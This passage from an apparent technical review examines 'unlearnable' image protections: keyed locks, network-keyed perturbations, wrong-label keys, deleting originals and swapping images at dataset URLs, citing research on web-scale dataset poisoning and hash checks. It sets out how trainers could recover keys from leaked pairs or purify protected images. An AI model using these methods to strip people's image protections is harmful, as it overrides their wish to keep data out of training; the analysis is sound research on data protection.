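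A trainer might also work out the key from leaked originals. Peng and Chen argue, without a test, that one original and its locked version are not enough. For the simpler lock, two pairs from the same class may be. In the cat example, a trainer who knows that 200 became 205 and 100 became 104 can write

$$200w+b=205,\qquad 100w+b=104.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w=1.01$, and then $b=3$. The same two pairs give the key at every position where the two originals differ. Rounding to whole brightness levels adds some error, which a few more pairs would reduce. This algebra is not a published attack, but it suggests that a few dozen leaked originals could be enough to recover all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The second version has no such shortcut, but a trainer could still try to learn to reverse it from examples, as BridgePure did for other protections.

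Even without a key or leaked clean images, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 65.53% when the training images had the simpler lock and 71.78% when they had the other lock. Both locks protected the images better than the original error-minimising noise, with which the model reached 85.89%.

### Using one network as the key

*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024) describes a way to let one network learn from protected images while keeping them unlearnable for others. The publisher chooses this network's design and its starting weights (the values of its parameters before training), which together act as the key.

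The method relies on gradients, like the company's noise above, but uses them to opposite ends. The publisher trains the authorised network on clean images and saves its weights at several stages $t$. It then trains a generator to alter the images so that at each stage the altered image $x_u$ gives nearly the same gradient as the original $x$:

$$\min\;\frac{1}{|\tau|\,n}\sum_{t\in\tau}\sum_{x}\Big(1-\cos\big(g_t(x),\,g_t(x_u)\big)\Big)$$

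Here $g_t(x)$ is the gradient image $x$ gives at stage $t$, $\tau$ is the set of saved stages, and $n$ is the number of images. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way. If the gradients match, the authorised network takes almost the same training steps as it would on clean images. A second term protects the images against other networks by moving their CLIP features away from those of the originals and towards the description of an unrelated class.

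On CIFAR-10, the authorised ResNet-18 reached 93.89% accuracy on the altered images, compared with 95.05% on the originals. Four other networks reached between 26.12% and 36.08% on the altered images. The lowest score came from another ResNet-18 with different starting weights, so knowing the authorised network's design is not enough to match its accuracy.

An outsider might instead use distillation, training a new network to copy the authorised network's outputs. A third term in the method makes this harder. Distillation reached between 32.08% and 47.59% with that term, and up to 87.10% without it.

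Ye and Wang assume that outsiders may have the authorised network, including its weights. But an outsider with the starting weights can train the network as the authorised user does and get a model with about 94% accuracy, and an outsider with the finished network doesn't need to train anything. The method mainly stops outsiders from transferring what the authorised network has learned to a different network, so a publisher who wants to prevent them from having any accurate model must keep the weights secret.

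Authorising more networks weakens the protection. With two, the accuracy of an unauthorised simple network rose from 26.46% to 43.28%.

### Wrong labels as a key

For error-maximising noise, a list of labels can partly replace a key. In the relabelling test described earlier, from their paper on adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues reached 75.69% accuracy by labelling each image with the frozen network's full list of probabilities. With only the network's single best guess as the label, a ResNet-18 reached 78.98%, compared with 94.56% on clean images. Four other networks reached between 74.33% and 78.55%.

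They also removed all the cat pictures from such a training set. The new network could still recognise cats in clean pictures, because it had learned cat features from pictures of something else that the noise had pushed towards "cat".

A publisher could keep the list of wrong labels, delete the clean images, and still train a fairly good model, though its accuracy would be about 15 points lower. An authorised user would need only the list, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 digits. If the list leaked, anyone with the published images could train the same model. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a release design.

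With targeted noise, a trainer may be able to correct the labels without the publisher's network. If the noise pushes every dog towards "cat", and the trained model labels most of ten clean cat photos "dog", the trainer can rename that answer "cat". A few clean photos of each class would be enough to find all the swaps. Fowl and colleagues found that networks trained on this noise mix up the same classes as the publisher's network, but they didn't test whether renaming restores useful accuracy.

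### What deletion prevents

Ye and Wang design their method on the assumption that the altered images permanently replace the originals, so that neither the publisher nor anyone else still has them. Their experiments don't measure how much protection deletion adds, because the outsiders in them have only protected images to train on. Most conclusions about deletion are therefore inferences from experiments on leaks.

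Deleting the originals removes one danger, that somebody will steal or leak the private store. This danger grows the longer the store is kept. If a store had a 2% chance of leaking each year, it would have a 33% chance of leaking within 20 years, and a face may need protection for that long.

The publisher also has to delete any backups of the originals, the noise, and any key. Anyone who has the noise can subtract it from the protected images. A network trained on the clean images doesn't store them as files, but a rival who steals it has an accurate model and can use it to relabel error-maximising images.

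Deleting the originals doesn't remove copies that other people already have. Fowl and colleagues mention earlier scrapes as one way for a trainer to get clean images, and they tested training on a mix of clean and protected images. When a tenth of ImageNet was clean, a network trained on that tenth alone reached 45.18% accuracy, and adding the protected images raised this to 47.81%. If a rival scraped a tenth of a company's originals before the company deleted them, the rival would still get about 70% of the accuracy that the full clean set gives.

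Deletion also can't remove pictures that the publisher never had. Jiang and colleagues stress that publishers can protect only their own data, while trainers can collect similar images from elsewhere. If a woman deletes every original photo of herself, her friends still have their pictures of her from a wedding, and a stranger can photograph her tomorrow. Since one clean photo was enough to defeat Fawkes and LowKey in one test, deleting her originals would probably do little to protect her. Photos taken before the protection tools existed cause the same problem.

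Deletion makes more sense when the publisher is the only source. A laboratory might have the only microscope images of a material it invented. If it has never published or shared the clean versions, and nobody else can make the material, deleting them removes the only collection that could leak. A trainer could still attack the protection with a purifier that needs no clean images of the same kind, or with matched pairs of clean and protected images made by running other pictures through a public protection tool.

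### Replacing an image at the same address

Many publishers will already have clean images online when they decide to protect them. They can delete each clean file and put the protected copy at the same web address. This can affect training because many large datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied what happens when an image at one of these addresses changes. The list and captions stay the same, and everyone who downloads the dataset after the change gets the new file. The paper is about attackers who buy expired web domains and put harmful images there, so applying its results to protective changes is an inference, but the mechanism is the same.

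People also keep downloading these datasets years after their release. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and counted the requests sent to them. They estimated that Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018, was still being downloaded at least 29 times a month in 2022 and 2023. A photographer who replaced a file years after the dataset came out could therefore still get the new version to some people training models, but not to those who had already downloaded the original.

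As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommended recording a hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different code. A downloader can compute the hash of each file it receives and discard any image whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the most popular download program can check them.

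A trainer who uses this check will exclude protected images, because they fail it. As with detection, this suits a photographer who wants her work left out but not a publisher who wants to ruin the trainer's model. Some datasets instead use a perceptual hash, which is meant to ignore small changes, so a protected image would probably pass.

A failed check is weak evidence of why the image changed. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions again in 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the files from 2018. The other 1.8 million had changed, often for harmless reasons such as resizing or compression. If one in 1,000 of the images still online were protected, about one in 600 of the changed files would be protected. Trainers who discard every changed image also lose most of the dataset, so many may choose not to check.

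The recorded hash can also help a trainer find the original. If an archived copy has the same hash, the trainer knows it is the file the publisher replaced and can use the old and new files as a matched pair.

### What the publisher gives up

A publisher who deletes the originals has the same images as everyone else. If a company did this with ImageNet and then trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, its model would reach 37.58% accuracy, the same as its rivals' models. Both the company and its rivals could do better by using a countermeasure. The company can avoid this problem for a while by training its model before deleting the images. It won't be able to train a better design on them later unless it uses a method like Ye and Wang's, which works only for the network it chose in advance.

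Testing the protection also becomes harder, because measuring clean test accuracy requires clean images. So does computing the learnability certificate of Wang and colleagues, who point out that the publisher can use new samples of the same kind. A publisher could therefore photograph new subjects or keep a small test set. With 500 test images, it could measure an accuracy of 15% to within about three percentage points. But 500 clean images, together with access to the protection tool, were also enough for BridgePure to undo most of the protection on CIFAR-10, so a test set of that size could be dangerous if it leaked. The publisher can reduce this risk by taking new photos for each test and deleting them afterwards.

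If the protection fails, the publisher has no clean images from which to make a new version. Adding a second perturbation to the protected images could move some values 16 levels away from the original instead of 8, making the change easier to see. The new noise may also be harder to make. The error-minimising method stops once its source model classifies nearly all the images correctly, and a model that has learned the old noise may reach that point almost at once. Error-maximising noise needs a network trained on clean images, so the publisher would have to keep one or train one on other people's data. No experiment seems to have tested protecting images a second time without the originals. Even if it works, a trainer can still use the old version, as the version-switch experiment with Fawkes showed.

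Outsiders may still be able to get good copies after the publisher deletes the originals. In the BridgePure tests on small photos and faces, Wang and colleagues found that people couldn't tell the purified images from the originals. A trainer who purified the published images this way would have better copies than the publisher, unless the publisher purified its own images too.
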